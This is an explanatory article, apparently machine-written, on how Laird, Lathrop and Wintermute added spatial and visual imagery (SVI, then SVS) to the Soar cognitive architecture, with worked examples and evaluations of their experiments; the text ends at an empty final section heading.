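# Spatial and visual imagery in the Soar cognitive architecture: the work of John Laird, Scott Lathrop and Samuel Wintermute

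## What is Soar, and why did Laird want it to have more than symbols?

Soar is a general-purpose AI system that John Laird, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, has developed since the early 1980s, at first with Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom. For most of its history, Soar described the world only in symbols, meaning discrete statements such as "block A is on block B". Between about 2007 and 2012, Laird and two doctoral students, Scott Lathrop and Samuel Wintermute, added memories that hold both the shapes and positions of objects and pictures of them. A Soar program could then imagine a scene, change it, and read new facts off the result. The researchers called this imagery, after the human ability to picture things in the mind.

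Soar is a cognitive architecture, the part of an intelligent system that stays the same from task to task. In *Extending the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2008), Laird defines an architecture as a set of memories for storing knowledge, processing units that work on it, and languages for representing it. Knowledge particular to a task, such as how to stack blocks or fly a plane, is added by a programmer or learned by the system. The architecture is somewhat like a computer and the knowledge like its programs, except that an architecture involves much stronger commitments about how thinking works. Laird proposed putting imagery into the architecture so that any task could draw on it, a far bigger step than writing a map-reading routine for one program.

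### How Soar decides

Soar's working memory is a short-term store of symbols describing the current situation, including what the agent perceives, its goals and what it has just worked out. Soar represents its knowledge of how to act as if-then rules. A rule fires when its conditions match something in working memory, and all the matching rules fire in parallel. Most rule-based systems decide what to do by picking one rule to fire, but Soar chooses between operators. An operator is a unit of action or thought, such as moving a block or adding two numbers, and separate rules propose it, evaluate it and carry it out.

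Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, illustrates the process with an agent that must build a tower of blocks at a particular spot. Suppose there are two stacks, A on B and C on D, and that C and D already belong to the tower. Working memory holds on(A, B) and on(C, D), and also the facts that nothing lies on A or on C. One step then goes like this:

1. A proposal rule matches any clear block that sits on another block, and proposes moving it to the table. It fires twice, which gives two candidate operators, "unstack A" and "unstack C".
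2. An evaluation rule rejects any operator that would move a block already in the tower. It records a preference against "unstack C".
3. The decision procedure, a fixed part of the architecture, combines the preferences and selects "unstack A".
4. An application rule detects the selected operator and writes a command for the robot arm into working memory, from where it goes to the motor system.

Once the arm has moved, perception replaces on(A, B) with on(A, table). The proposal rule no longer matches A, and Soar withdraws the proposal.

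If there were also a third stack, E on F, and no rule for choosing between A and E, the decision procedure would not know enough to choose. Laird calls this an impasse. Soar responds by opening a substate, in which the agent works on the choice itself using the same cycle of proposing, evaluating and applying operators. It might try each move in thought and compare the outcomes. A learning mechanism called chunking then turns the answer into a new rule, so that the same impasse need not come up again. Substates are also a natural place for an agent to imagine an action before taking it.

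Everything in this example is a symbol. The statement on(A, B) leaves out how large A is and how far it hangs over the edge of B. For building towers, this omission is mostly useful, since one rule covers blocks of every size. But if the agent has to judge whether its gripper will fit between two stacks, statements like on(A, B) won't help, however many there are, unless somebody foresaw the question and supplied one that answers it.

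### One scene in three forms

In their first joint paper on the subject, *Towards Incorporating Visual Imagery into a Cognitive Architecture* (2007), Lathrop and Laird set out the alternatives by describing a yellow can standing on a blue box in three different ways.

| Representation | The can on the box | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | object(can), object(box), color(can, yellow), color(box, blue), on(can, box) | General reasoning about qualities and relations |
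| Quantitative spatial | A can of radius 1 and height 5, placed at (2, 1, 2); a box 10 long, 6 wide and 4 high, placed at (0, 0, 0) | Reasoning about distance, direction and size |
| Depictive | An array of pixels showing a yellow can on a blue box | Detecting visual features, and comparing exact shapes |

The symbolic version is the easiest to combine with other knowledge. It allows "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some", so a rule can refer to every can that is not on a box. The quantitative version keeps labels for the objects but attaches numbers to them, and an agent can derive new facts from those numbers by arithmetic. For instance, it can work out whether the can sticks out over the side of the box. If the first two coordinates are the horizontal centres of the two objects, with the first measured along the box's length, the can reaches from 1 to 3 along a box that reaches from −5 to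 5, and from 0 to 2 across a box that reaches from −3 to 3. The agent can therefore conclude that the can is well inside the edges, even though nobody wrote that fact down beforehand.

In the depictive version, the array is laid out like the scene, so neighbouring pixels show neighbouring points. Lathrop and Laird give examples of questions that call for it, such as whether the letter A has an enclosed space and whether Michigan's lower peninsula is wider in the middle than Ohio. Height, width and location are not enough to answer the second question, because the answer depends on the outlines.

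Each form is more specific than the one above it. The statement on(can, box) is true of endlessly many arrangements, but a picture has to show a particular one. Lathrop and Laird conclude that before an agent can turn qualitative symbols into a picture, it must use the quantitative form to specify each object's location, size and orientation. They also cite brain-imaging work in which some spatial imagery tasks activated the parietal cortex but not the visual cortex, which suggests that people too have a spatial format separate from the pictorial one.

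### Laird's case for adding imagery

In 2008, Laird counted eight major versions of Soar since 1982. They had all kept to "pure symbolic processing", with long-term knowledge stored only as rules. Soar agents had modelled a range of human behaviour and acted in complex, changing simulations. Laird still called the generality and power of symbols "unmatched", but complained that Soar lacked several abilities that people take for granted, including imagery, episodic memory (a record of past experiences), emotion and reinforcement learning. Laird said the field had neglected these abilities for some twenty years because researchers had mostly studied short tasks like those used in psychology laboratories, and such tasks seldom require them.

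Imagery uses numbers differently from most of the other additions to Soar. Reinforcement learning, for example, attaches a numerical value to an operator to influence which operator Soar selects, but the description of the world remains symbolic. With imagery, the numbers and pixels are themselves a description of the world, and the agent reasons with them. Rules still control the process. They issue commands to construct or examine an image, as though the imagery system were an external device, and the findings return to working memory as symbols by the same route as perception.

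Laird gives two reasons for wanting Soar to have more than symbols. The first is efficiency. He says that with imagery, Soar had solved spatial problems "orders of magnitude faster" and with much less task knowledge, though the 2008 paper gives no timings to support the phrase. The second is that imagery allows some processing that symbols alone do not. His example is picking out the capital letters that are symmetric about a vertical axis (A, H, I, M, O, T, U, V, W, X and Y).

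A year later, Lathrop and Laird broadened the argument in *Extending Cognitive Architectures with Mental Imagery* (2009). They start from a view they credit to the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and the computer scientist B. Chandrasekaran, that perceptual processing should take part directly in thinking as well as supply information. Existing architectures did not use perception this way. ACT-R, the main rival to Soar, had perceptual and motor modules, but its designers used them to predict how long human actions take. Other researchers had attached more realistic perception to an architecture, usually with components made for one domain. According to Lathrop and Laird, these designs are all built on the assumption that cognition has no further use for perceptual machinery once the input has arrived. They proposed reusing that machinery on imagined scenes, so that an agent that can measure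 the distance between two objects it sees could do the same for two objects it imagines.

This is a claim about what an agent can do. Laird's stated aim in 2008 was "additional functionality", inspired by human abilities, and Lathrop and Laird likewise name new capabilities as their primary goal. Neither paper offers a theory of how symbols get their meaning, the question philosophers call symbol grounding. In his 2022 introduction, Laird does write that many symbols in working memory must be "grounded in the perception of objects in the world", but he is describing a practical requirement for agents in real environments. The symbol for a block should stay tied to the block the camera sees. He then discusses the efficiency of imagery.

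### The imagery debate and the argument from efficiency

The background to the Soar work is a long dispute in psychology about what mental images are. Stephen Kosslyn, on whose work Lathrop and Laird drew heavily, holds that human imagery is depictive, meaning that the mind builds something like a picture in a "visual buffer" and inspects it with some of the machinery of sight. Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, replies that the evidence fits a simpler account. When people imagine a baseball in flight, the ball may follow a plausible curve only because they know how balls fly and make the image behave accordingly. Pylyshyn's "null hypothesis" is that imagery uses the same format and processes as any other reasoning and differs only in its subject matter, which is how things look. Pylyshyn admits to not believing this "in my heart of hearts", but holds it provisionally because nobody has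 yet said clearly what the special format would be.

John Anderson, the psychologist who also developed ACT-R, argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) that experiments on behaviour could not settle the matter. A theory of representation makes no predictions until it specifies which processes operate on the representation, so two theories with different representations can predict the same behaviour if their processes are suitably adjusted.

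Anderson's worked example is an experiment in which people see a tilted letter and must say whether it is normal or a mirror image. In the pictorial model the letter is a grid of ones and zeros. A process T rotates the grid by a small angle, again and again, until the letter is upright, and a process D compares it with a stored upright copy. In the rival model the letter R is a list of propositions giving its line segments, their lengths, and the angles between them and the letter's axis. Let f be the function that converts a grid into such a list, and suppose that it is reversible, so that no distinction gets lost. Then one can define

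T\* = f T f⁻¹ and D\* = D f⁻¹.

T\* turns the list back into a grid, rotates the grid, and converts the result into a list again, so the second model gives the same answers as the first after the same number of steps. T\* can also work without the grid, because a rotation changes only the angle of orientation in the list, and T\* can adjust that angle a little at a time.

The weakest part of Anderson's argument is its assumption of a reversible function. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, listed this assumption among five fallacies and denied that Anderson's theorem supports the conclusions drawn from it. The assumption also matters for Soar. Anderson's propositional R contains lengths and angles, so it would count as quantitative in Lathrop and Laird's scheme. The proposition on(can, box) by itself contains neither, so no function can recover the original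 picture from it.

Anderson did allow that physiology, parsimony and efficiency, as well as behaviour, might help to choose between theories. Efficiency was the obvious one for people building machines to take up. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, compared diagrams with sentences that carry the same information. A diagram arranges its information by location in a plane, so it often displays what a reader of the sentences would have to compute, "sometimes at great cost". Waszek (2022), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, recounts that Herbert Simon had hoped to resolve the imagery debate by reducing the difference between images and sentences to how much computation each requires.

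Scott Huffman and Laird had applied similar reasoning to action in 1992. If an agent moves the box in a symbolic description, it needs rules to revise every statement about what is now near, touching or to the left of what. With a spatial representation, it changes one position and works out whichever relations it needs. This argument is attractive because it does not depend on who is right about human imagery. Even if Pylyshyn's null hypothesis is true of people, a robot may still save time by keeping coordinates.

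According to Wintermute's *Imagery in Cognitive Architecture* (2011), earlier functional arguments for imagery generally held that the two kinds of representation can in principle encode the same information, so the benefit of imagery must be faster inference. That fits Laird's first reason well but not his second, because if symbols can encode everything a picture can, they can also reveal which letters are symmetric. Lathrop and Laird are more careful in their 2007 paper, where they say that symbolic or quantitative representations cannot solve such letter tasks "without explicitly encoding every feature". On that reading, "not possible" means not possible unless a programmer has put the answers in beforehand. This is weaker than a proof of impossibility, but it is arguably more important for a system meant to cope with tasks its programmers never thought of.

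### Who did what, and when

Lathrop's 2007 paper with Laird presented an early version of SVI (Spatial-Visual Imagery), the extension that was the subject of Lathrop's 2008 doctoral thesis. By the time of the 2009 paper, Lathrop was at the United States Military Academy at West Point. Wintermute had meanwhile begun to extend the spatial side of the system, and became the main developer of its successor, SVS (Spatial/Visual System). Wintermute's thesis followed in 2010. In 2011 all three published *Exploring the Functional Advantages of Spatial and Visual Cognition* in the journal *Topics in Cognitive Science*.

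Wintermute alone wrote the fullest statement of the theory, *Imagery in cognitive architecture*, which dates from March 2011 and appeared in *Cognitive Systems Research* in 2012. *Imagery in cognitive architecture* describes Lathrop's system as a "pilot implementation". It also departs from the efficiency argument because, Wintermute argues, the symbols available to a general-purpose agent will probably leave out details that its tasks require. Laird's 2008 paper does not make this argument about missing details.

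## How did Lathrop and Laird give Soar visual imagery, and did it help?

SVI is a separate module from Soar, with its own memories and processes. Soar's rules can use the shapes and pictures in SVI only by sending it commands and reading the symbols it returns. Lathrop and Laird contrast this design with one by Unmesh Kurup and B. Chandrasekaran, who were adding diagrams to Soar at about the same time and proposed a single working memory for both symbols and diagrams.

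### SVI's memories

The Object Map holds the quantitative version of the scene as a scene graph, a branching data structure common in computer graphics. The whole scene is at the top, with the objects below it and the parts of each object below that. A car, for instance, branches into a frame and four wheels. The branches store numbers for position, rotation and scale, so when SVI moves the car, the wheels move with it. The bottom level holds the shapes, as three-dimensional meshes, and their surface textures. All four wheels can share one mesh. Lathrop and Laird suppose that the map holds about four or five objects at a time, a figure they take from research on human working memory.

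The Visual Buffer is a set of two-dimensional bitmaps, at least one of which shows the perceived or imagined scene from a particular viewpoint. SVI draws an imagined scene from the Object Map, much as a video game draws a frame from its model of the world. It creates further bitmaps as needed for intermediate work.

Perceptual long-term memory keeps a prototype of each object the agent knows, including its shape, its texture and the arrangement of its parts. A prototype has no location in a scene until the agent imagines the object there. SVI passes its results to Soar's rules through a shared short-term memory. This memory lists the objects in the current scene, their spatial relations and their visual features.

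Lathrop and Laird meant the same memories to serve perception too. An image from a camera would fill the Visual Buffer, and one process would mark the objects that stand out. "What" processes would then recognise those objects by comparing their features with the prototypes, while "where" processes would measure their positions and sizes and fill in the Object Map. The model follows psychological evidence that human vision and imagery share mechanisms, but they call the perceptual part "theoretical", and realistic perception was still a goal for them in 2009.

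### From a command to an answer

In their 2007 paper, Lathrop and Laird explain the steps with a robot laying one place at a dinner table. The robot prefers to put down the centre object first so that it can arrange the others around it. Its working memory contains relations such as "the fork is left of the plate", but not enough information to identify the centre object, so Soar reaches an impasse and opens a substate for imagery.

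The robot starts by constructing the scene. A Soar operator specifies the fork, the plate and the relation between them, and SVI retrieves the two shapes from long-term memory and gives them positions in the Object Map. The robot adds the remaining objects the same way, one at a time. Lathrop and Laird designed the system to build images part by part because people take longer to form images with more parts.

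Next, the robot can transform the scene by moving, turning or resizing an object, or by changing the viewpoint. This step was modelled on Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler's 1971 experiment on mental rotation. The place setting needs no transformation, so the robot goes straight to inspecting it and queries SVI for the centre object. Because positions are enough to answer this query, SVI computes the answer from the Object Map, without needing a picture, and returns it as a symbol.

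To work out how much wider the plate is than the napkin, the robot needs their exact outlines. In the remaining step, generation, SVI draws a bitmap by combining the shapes and colours from long-term memory with the positions in the Object Map. The robot can inspect the bitmap, add detail and inspect it again.

When SVI constructs an image, it has to turn "left of" into one particular position, and what the robot reads off the image may depend on that choice. Wintermute later dealt with this problem at length in his work on SVS.

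### Rules that match pictures

SVI can process its bitmaps with ordinary image-processing routines, such as edge detectors. It can also use pixel rewrite rules, which resemble Soar's if-then rules except that the condition and action are small pieces of a picture. The idea comes from George Furnas's *Formal Models for Imaginal Deduction* (1990). Furnas wanted to show that a program could make rigorous deductions with pictures instead of strings of symbols.

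In Furnas's example, a program counts the tangled, branching trees in a picture without ever holding a list of them. One set of rules removes the tips of the branches until each tree has shrunk to a dot. None of these rules joins two trees or splits one, so the number of separate pieces stays the same. More rules slide the dots into a row in the corner, turn each dot into a vertical bar and merge the bars into Roman numerals, with five bars becoming a V. The picture ends up as XII.

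A typical rule in SVI turns a gray pixel white if a black pixel is beside it. Another does the same for pixels that touch diagonally. A rule may apply in any of four rotations, some rules have priority over others, and SVI keeps applying them until nothing in the image matches.

Lathrop and Laird use such rules to find a path around obstacles. SVI first colours the obstacles yellow and everything else gray. It then spreads bands of four colours outward from one end of the route, each band one step further away than the last, and finally follows the bands to trace the path. A grid of three squares by three with the centre blocked is enough to illustrate the method. Suppose the top left square is red, and the rules turn a gray square blue if it is beside a red one, green if beside a blue one, white if beside a green one, and red if beside a white one. "Beside" here excludes diagonals. After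 four passes the grid looks like this, with the number of steps from the start in brackets:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | red (0) | blue (1) | green (2) |
| Middle | blue (1) | yellow, blocked | white (3) |
| Bottom | green (2) | white (3) | red (4) |

No rule changes a yellow square, so the colours spread around it. The path can be traced back from the bottom right by following the colours in reverse order. The red square there has two white neighbours, and either will do. From the white square on the right, the trace goes to green at the top right, blue at the top centre and red at the start of the path. This route has four steps, the fewest possible. The colours can repeat over any distance because neighbouring open squares are never more than one band apart, so the previous colour always leads back towards the start.

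This procedure is called breadth-first search, and a program can run it just as well on a list of squares and their neighbours. A bitmap makes the list unnecessary because the layout of the array determines which squares are neighbours. So the method supports the argument from efficiency better than it supports any claim that symbols could not find the path.

### An earlier system with three formats

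CaMeRa (Tabachneck-Schijf, Leonardo and Simon, 1997) combined symbols, spatial structures and bitmaps before SVI did. It simulates an economics expert who teaches while drawing a graph on a blackboard. Its "Mind's Eye" consists of a bitmap and linked structures for objects and their locations. CaMeRa stores verbal knowledge separately, as lists of propositions.

Lathrop and Laird call CaMeRa perhaps the closest system to theirs, and say that SVI improves on it in two ways. CaMeRa handles only simple algebraic shapes, such as points and lines, whereas SVI accepts any shape. CaMeRa's spatial memory also records only where an object is, and leaves out its orientation, its size and how its parts fit together. (An earlier description by Leonardo, Tabachneck and Simon (1995), in *A Computational Model of Diagram Reading and Reasoning*, does mention size, but as part of an object's form.)

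But CaMeRa was arguably ahead on perception. Leonardo and colleagues had worked out how it could read a diagram from its pixels. For every pixel, the program counts how many of the eight surrounding pixels are on and compares the count with the average for the area. Where the two differ by more than a set proportion, it marks the spot as significant. On a graph, this picks out the ends of lines, their intersections and the labels. The program then moves a small window of attention from one marked spot to the next and compares what it finds there with patterns in long-term memory. The method was for line diagrams, which are much easier to read than the outdoor scenes Lathrop and Laird had in mind for SVI.

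### The tests of 2007

Lathrop and Laird first tried SVI on two problems that the agent represented entirely internally. One was a geometry problem from Larkin and Simon's work on diagrams. Line A is parallel to line B, line C crosses both, and line D bisects the stretch of C between them. The agent has to prove that the two resulting triangles are congruent by showing that two angles and the side between them in one triangle equal those in the other.

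A symbols-only agent solved the problem with operators that create geometric objects, such as a new vertex wherever two lines cross, and applied them until it had the objects it needed. It spent much of its time on objects that turned out to be irrelevant. The agent with SVI constructed the figure and inspected it for the features it needed. It finished sooner and used fewer rules, but Lathrop and Laird show both differences in bar charts and do not give the values in the text.

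Lathrop and Laird acknowledge that the symbolic agent needed rules for geometric knowledge that was built into SVI's operations, which partly explains why the agent with imagery needed fewer rules. Moving that knowledge into the architecture is a real saving if many tasks use those operations, but a single task can't establish that. The imagery agent's proof is also limited to the figure it measured, whereas the symbolic rules hold for every figure that fits the description.

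The other test followed an experiment by Stephen Kosslyn and William Thompson in which people heard the name of a letter, visualised it as a capital, then heard a cue such as "enclosed space" or "symmetry" and answered whether the letter had that feature. The Soar agent did the same with bitmaps. It used pixel rewrite rules to find enclosed spaces, and tested for symmetry by flipping the letter about its axis and comparing the result with the original. It detected curves with a variant of the Hough transform, an algebraic method that counts how many edge pixels could belong to each possible curve. Lathrop and Laird point out that this last process is not depictive, even though it works on a picture.

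People took 604 milliseconds on average to judge enclosed spaces, and Soar took 595. For symmetry, people averaged 778 milliseconds and Soar 643. Lathrop and Laird had scaled Soar's computing times to make them comparable with the human data, so the close match on enclosed spaces is less impressive than it looks. The spread of times on symmetry is more revealing, with a standard deviation of 104 milliseconds for people and only 12 for Soar. Lathrop and Laird suggest that people have to rotate the letter gradually and keep refreshing a fading image, while SVI flips it in one operation. They don't claim that their algorithms resemble human ones.

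The alphabet test shows that a Soar agent could answer such questions with imagery. It doesn't show how much better this was than using symbols alone, because the test didn't include a symbols-only agent.

### The scout experiment

The 2009 experiment used imagery in a changing environment, where the agent had to act on its conclusions. Inspired by the U.S. Army's work on robotic scouts, Lathrop and Laird simulated two scout vehicles watching three approaching enemy vehicles. A Soar agent controlled the lead vehicle, and a fixed script controlled its teammate. The team had to keep a commander informed of the enemy's position. Terrain hid the teammate from the lead, so the lead had to rely on messages about the teammate's position and sightings. The lead could also order the teammate to face a different way.

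With SVI, the lead placed imagined vehicles on its map and updated them as reports came in. If it had not located all the enemies it expected, it could use its knowledge of how the enemy usually fights to guess where the others were. If the team lost sight of a vehicle, the lead could keep moving the imagined one at the vehicle's known speed. It then drew each enemy's likely route to important ground, using the path-finding rules, and the area each scout could see.

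At this point the lead could query SVI for how much of a route the teammate's view covered. SVI first checked whether the view and the route overlapped and stored the overlap as a new shape, then measured that shape's length. The lead could try out other viewing directions in the same way before deciding whether to turn itself, its teammate or both. Neither step is specific to scouting, and the same process would work for measuring how much of a corridor a lamp lights.

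Lathrop and Laird compared this agent with two others. One had the same task knowledge but reasoned only with symbols. The other was a baseline in which both scouts looked straight ahead, sent reports and never repositioned. Lathrop and Laird averaged the results over 30 trials.

Lathrop and Laird mainly measured how much the commander knew at each moment. An enemy counts positively if its reported location is within a 500 by 500 metre area of its true location at that moment, and negatively if not. The score is the average over the three enemies, from 1 for perfect information to −1 for none. For comparison, they calculated the score of a team whose scouts each picked one enemy at the start and followed it to the end. That team would locate two enemies perfectly and lose the third, so it would score (1 + 1 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. A team that tracked only one enemy would score −0.33.

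The agent with SVI did best. The commander's information improved faster after first contact and stayed good for longer, and the team sent more observation reports. Lathrop and Laird attribute these results to more accurate analysis. The symbols-only agent also repositioned the team, but it often turned a scout too far or not far enough, so it missed important sightings. Since the team with SVI sent more reports, imagery did not seem to keep the agent from its other work of observing and communicating.

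The size of the advantage is hard to judge because the averages for the three agents appear only in graphs and the text reports no statistical test. Because the experiment was a simulation, SVI also did not have to recognise vehicles in real camera images. On a real battlefield, recognition mistakes would carry over into the imagined scene, and the experiment does not show how well the agent would cope with them.

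Lathrop and Laird presented the experiment as a test of a stronger claim, that imagery provides "functional capability that the system cannot achieve without it". The results don't support "cannot", because the symbols-only agent did the same job, though less accurately. Soar's rules can do arithmetic, so a programmer could give them formulas for bearings, fields of view and routes. This would be laborious and would amount to rebuilding much of SVI out of rules, which is a good reason to want SVI. But the gap between the two agents depends on how well somebody wrote the symbolic one. Giving both agents the same task knowledge shows what SVI adds to one particular set of rules, and someone who had to manage without SVI would have written different rules.

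The experiment also doesn't show how much the pictures themselves helped, because Lathrop and Laird's agent had both the Object Map and the Visual Buffer, while the symbolic agent had neither. An agent with only the Object Map could have calculated bearings and distances from coordinates, and might have performed nearly as well without bitmaps. This matters because Lathrop and Laird argue that a general system needs all three formats, and they hoped to provide evidence for depictive representations to researchers who planned to add only spatial ones to ACT-R.

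## How does the Spatial/Visual System connect Soar's symbols to space?

SVI's successor, the Spatial/Visual System (SVS), still has a memory for pixels but works mostly with coordinates. It sits between Soar's working memory and the outside world. Perception fills a detailed scene in SVS, and Soar's rules examine and change that scene through commands, as they did with SVI. SVS treats imagined objects added by rules just like perceived ones.

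Wintermute calls the scene a concrete representation, meaning a highly detailed one. It consists of labelled polyhedrons (solid shapes with flat faces) in two or three dimensions. In theory, SVS should build the scene from raw camera pixels. Wintermute did not attempt this because general-purpose machine perception was an unsolved problem. Instead, a separate program for each task gave SVS the shapes and positions of individual objects.

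### What the rules can see

In Wintermute's version, the rules work with perceptual pointers and the answers to their queries, never with coordinates. Each pointer is a token that names one object in the scene, and SVS always lists the pointers in a special area of working memory. A pointer contains no information about shape or position, but when a rule includes one in a command, SVS uses it to look up the object.

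Wintermute calls the answering of queries "predicate extraction". A predicate here is a statement about particular objects, such as "A intersects B", which SVS checks against the shapes and positions in the scene. SVS has a fixed library of predicates, covering relations such as intersection, distance and direction. The library is the same for every task, and only the choice of queries varies. Answering on request also saves work, because a rule can query only the pair of objects it needs. A system that always reported which objects were left of which would have to check all 380 ordered pairs among 20 objects and keep the results up to date as things moved.

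Soar's rules can change the scene before querying it. The fixed library would severely limit them if they could query only the scene as perceived. Wintermute gives SVS three ways to change the scene: retrieving an object from memory, creating one from a description, and simulating motion.

### Adding imagined objects

Retrieval is the simplest operation. SVS has a long-term perceptual memory for shapes, pictures and motions, much like SVI's store of prototypes, and a rule can make SVS place a remembered object in the scene.

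Predicate projection is roughly extraction in reverse. Soar supplies a description, and SVS creates an object that fits it. In Wintermute's example, "a line between A and B", only one line fits if A and B are points. But many positions fit "a block to the left of B", so SVS has to pick one, as SVI did. One way to avoid this is to give a more precise description. In *Using Diverse Cognitive Mechanisms for Action Modeling* (2010), Laird, Xu and Wintermute described a block-stacking agent that imagines each moved block centred on top of its destination.

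### Is C between A and B?

Projection and extraction together let an agent work out whether one object is between two others without a predicate for "between". Suppose A is at (0, 0), B is at (10, 0), and C is a square with side length 2, centred at (5, 0.5). Working memory holds a pointer to each object but nothing about where they are.

1. A rule asks SVS to project a line from A to B.
2. SVS follows the two pointers, finds the coordinates and adds the line to the scene. A pointer to the line, say L, appears in working memory.
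3. Another rule asks whether L intersects C.
4. SVS compares the shapes. C extends from 4 to 6 horizontally and from −0.5 to 1.5 vertically, so the line, which runs along height 0, passes through it. SVS returns "true".
5. A final rule adds between(C, A, B) to working memory.

If C is centred at (5, 3) instead, it extends from 2 to 4 vertically, so the line passes underneath it and SVS returns "false". A square centred at (12, 0) also fails the test, because the line stops at B.

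The test is strict. With C centred at (5, 1.5), its lower edge is half a unit above the line, so C fails the test, although many people would say it was still between A and B. If near misses matter in a task, the agent needs to imagine something wider than a line. The agent's rules define "between", so a programmer can change the definition without altering SVS. But SVS does only the geometry, so the agent still needs to know that drawing a line is a good way to answer the question.

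### Motion models

Some results are hard to describe in advance or retrieve from memory. Where a car ends up after ten seconds of steering depends on every small turn along the way. For such cases SVS uses a motion model, a procedure that moves an imagined object step by step. Wintermute explains the idea with a car steering towards a goal. Soar supplies a pointer to the car and another to the goal, and at each step the model does the following:

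1. It measures the angle between the direction the car is facing and the direction of the goal.
2. It sets the steering in proportion to that angle, up to a maximum.
3. It puts the steering angle and the length of the time step into equations for how a car responds, and moves the imagined car accordingly.

For instance, if the steering matches the measured angle up to a limit of 30 degrees, a goal 12 degrees to the left produces 12 degrees of left steering, and a goal 50 degrees to the left produces 30. Soar's rules can check whether the imagined car has hit anything without doing any of this arithmetic.

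Wintermute uses the term simulative imagery for imagining an action in the concrete scene to predict what the agent would perceive if it took that action. The same steering procedure could drive a real car by sending the angle to the steering system instead of to the equations. However, Wintermute had implemented only the imagined driving and had not used SVS on a real robot.

The motion models in this version were hand-written C++ functions. Wintermute counts them as task knowledge, separate from the fixed architecture. That seems right, since a general theory of thinking need not include the steering equations of a car. But SVS supplied only a place for these models, so a programmer had to write one for each new kind of movement. Wintermute left a uniform way of representing motions, and a way of learning them, for future work.

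### Differences from SVI, and a rival design

SVS passes results to the rules through working memory instead of the shared short-term memory that SVI used. Pointers to the objects are always in working memory, but SVS adds relations only on request. Its queries are also richer than SVI's, because a rule can create a helper object, such as a line, and then query it. SVI had done something similar with the overlap between a route and a scout's view. SVS can also simulate any motion that a programmer can write as a function, not only the steady motion of SVI's imagined vehicles.

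Both systems keep symbols and shapes in separate memories. *A Bimodal Cognitive Architecture* (Chandrasekaran and Kurup, 2006) describes a rival system, biSoar, which attaches diagrams made of points, curves and regions directly to statements in working memory, so that on(A, B) can come with a drawing of A on B. A rule can then test the drawing itself, whereas the same test in SVS requires a query and a reply. In one of the paper's examples, a rule proposes moving A if the goal is on(A, B) and the diagram shows A somewhere else, and another rule makes the move in the diagram.

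The choice affects learning because chunking, Soar's learning mechanism, builds new rules from what the agent used in working memory. A rule learned in biSoar can therefore contain a piece of a diagram. Chandrasekaran and Kurup keep only the details the agent attended to, so if it attended only to the two ends of a winding road, the new rule contains a straight line. They wanted this result because people also tend to straighten roads when they draw a route from memory. But a straightened road would be little use for predicting whether a truck can get round a bend.

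Laird says that separate memories let designers optimise the processing of each kind of representation, but require an interface to pass information between them. That interface turned out to hinder learning.

### One way among several to predict an action

When an agent can't decide between actions, it often helps to predict what each would do. In their 2010 paper, Laird and colleagues gave Soar five ways of doing so. The agent can apply rules that describe the action's effects, recall what happened when it took the action before, or follow stored instructions for working out the result. It can also imagine the action in SVS, or break it into simpler actions and predict those. The agent uses rules first. If none match, it tries the other methods in an order the researchers chose.

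Soar usually needs slow methods less over time because chunking turns their results into rules, but it can't do this with imagery. A learned rule has to depend on the symbols in working memory, and those symbols don't determine what SVS will find. In the "between" example, working memory contains the same three pointers whether C is centred at height 0.5 or height 3, but the answers differ. If Soar learned from the first scene that C is between A and B whenever those pointers are present, the rule would be wrong in the second.

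The paper demonstrates the combination with a board game. The agent slides a marker along a series of paths and scores points for the objects it touches: 20 for a $, 10 for an X and 5 for a Y. It can see the objects and paths but has to predict which objects the marker will touch, and at first it knows only what a $ is worth. In the first game, it imagines both opening paths and finds that the marker would touch an X on one and a Y on the other. It doesn't know what either is worth, so it chooses at random and gets the Y. Later it has to choose between a path to another Y and a path to a $. It remembers scoring 5 points for the first Y, so it takes the $. It finishes with 35 points.

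By the second game, the agent has also learned what an X is worth. It recalls the results of paths it has already taken, imagines the ones it hasn't tried, and scores the maximum of 40. By the fourth game, learned rules have replaced its use of past experiences, but it still needs imagery for the untried paths.

Imagery is most useful in this game when the agent lacks experience. Laird and colleagues predict a similar shift in people. Someone new to a spatial task should at first report picturing the outcome, then report remembering it, and after enough practice be unable to explain the choice. The paper includes no human experiment to test this. The game also suits memory because its objects stay in the same places. If they moved a little each time, past results would be less reliable and the agent would presumably have to keep imagining outcomes.

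### Robots and learned motion

In *Cognitive Robotics Using the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, Laird, Kinkade and colleagues (2012) described a Soar agent that controlled a small robot in an office building. The agent explored, carried blocks to a storage room and patrolled. For long experiments, they ran the same agent in simulation. The real robot also received simulated information about rooms and objects.

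They also added laser mapping so that the agent could build its own map. A scanner measured distances at 180 points across a half-circle, and software combined the scans with the wheels' movement to estimate the building's layout and the robot's position in it. A separate module built the map and sent descriptions of rooms and doorways straight to working memory, although SVS would have been a natural place for the map. The mapping shows that Soar can use specialised perception software, but it isn't evidence for SVS.

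The paper's work on motion bears more directly on SVS, because it describes how an agent could learn the kind of model that Wintermute had written by hand. The model is a function

y = f(x, u),

where x is a list of numbers describing the scene, u is an action, such as the voltages for the robot's two wheel motors, and y is the scene that results. A single simple formula for f won't do, because objects behave differently when they touch. A falling ball is one example. Let v be its upward speed in metres per second, with time steps of a tenth of a second and gravity rounded to 10. In the air, v becomes v − 1 at each step. If the ball keeps four fifths of its speed when it bounces, v becomes −0.8v on contact with the ground. So a ball with v = −5 goes to −6 in the air but to 4 when it bounces.

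The system sorts the movements it has observed into groups, one for each kind of behaviour, and fits a linear function to each. It then trains a decision tree (a sequence of yes-or-no tests) to predict the group, and so which function to use, from relations in the scene such as contacting(ball, ground). Using relations should help the model generalise, since a ball can bounce off surfaces at different heights, such as a table or a floor.

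Soar can then give SVS an instruction such as "make contacting(robot, block1) true", and SVS uses the model to search for motor voltages that will take the robot to the block. The search may fail, and success may have side effects, such as ending the robot's contact with another block. Learned models are a promising replacement for hand-written functions, but the method assumes that the agent can observe everything that affects the motion. The 2012 paper gives no figures for the models' accuracy.

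In another project in the paper, a human instructor taught a robot arm phrases such as "to the right of" by describing coloured blocks on a table. The agent linked each phrase to basic spatial relations that SVS extracted from the scene, and could then answer questions about new arrangements. This is some support for Wintermute's fixed library, because the agent learned new spatial concepts without a new predicate for each.

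### SVS in Soar today

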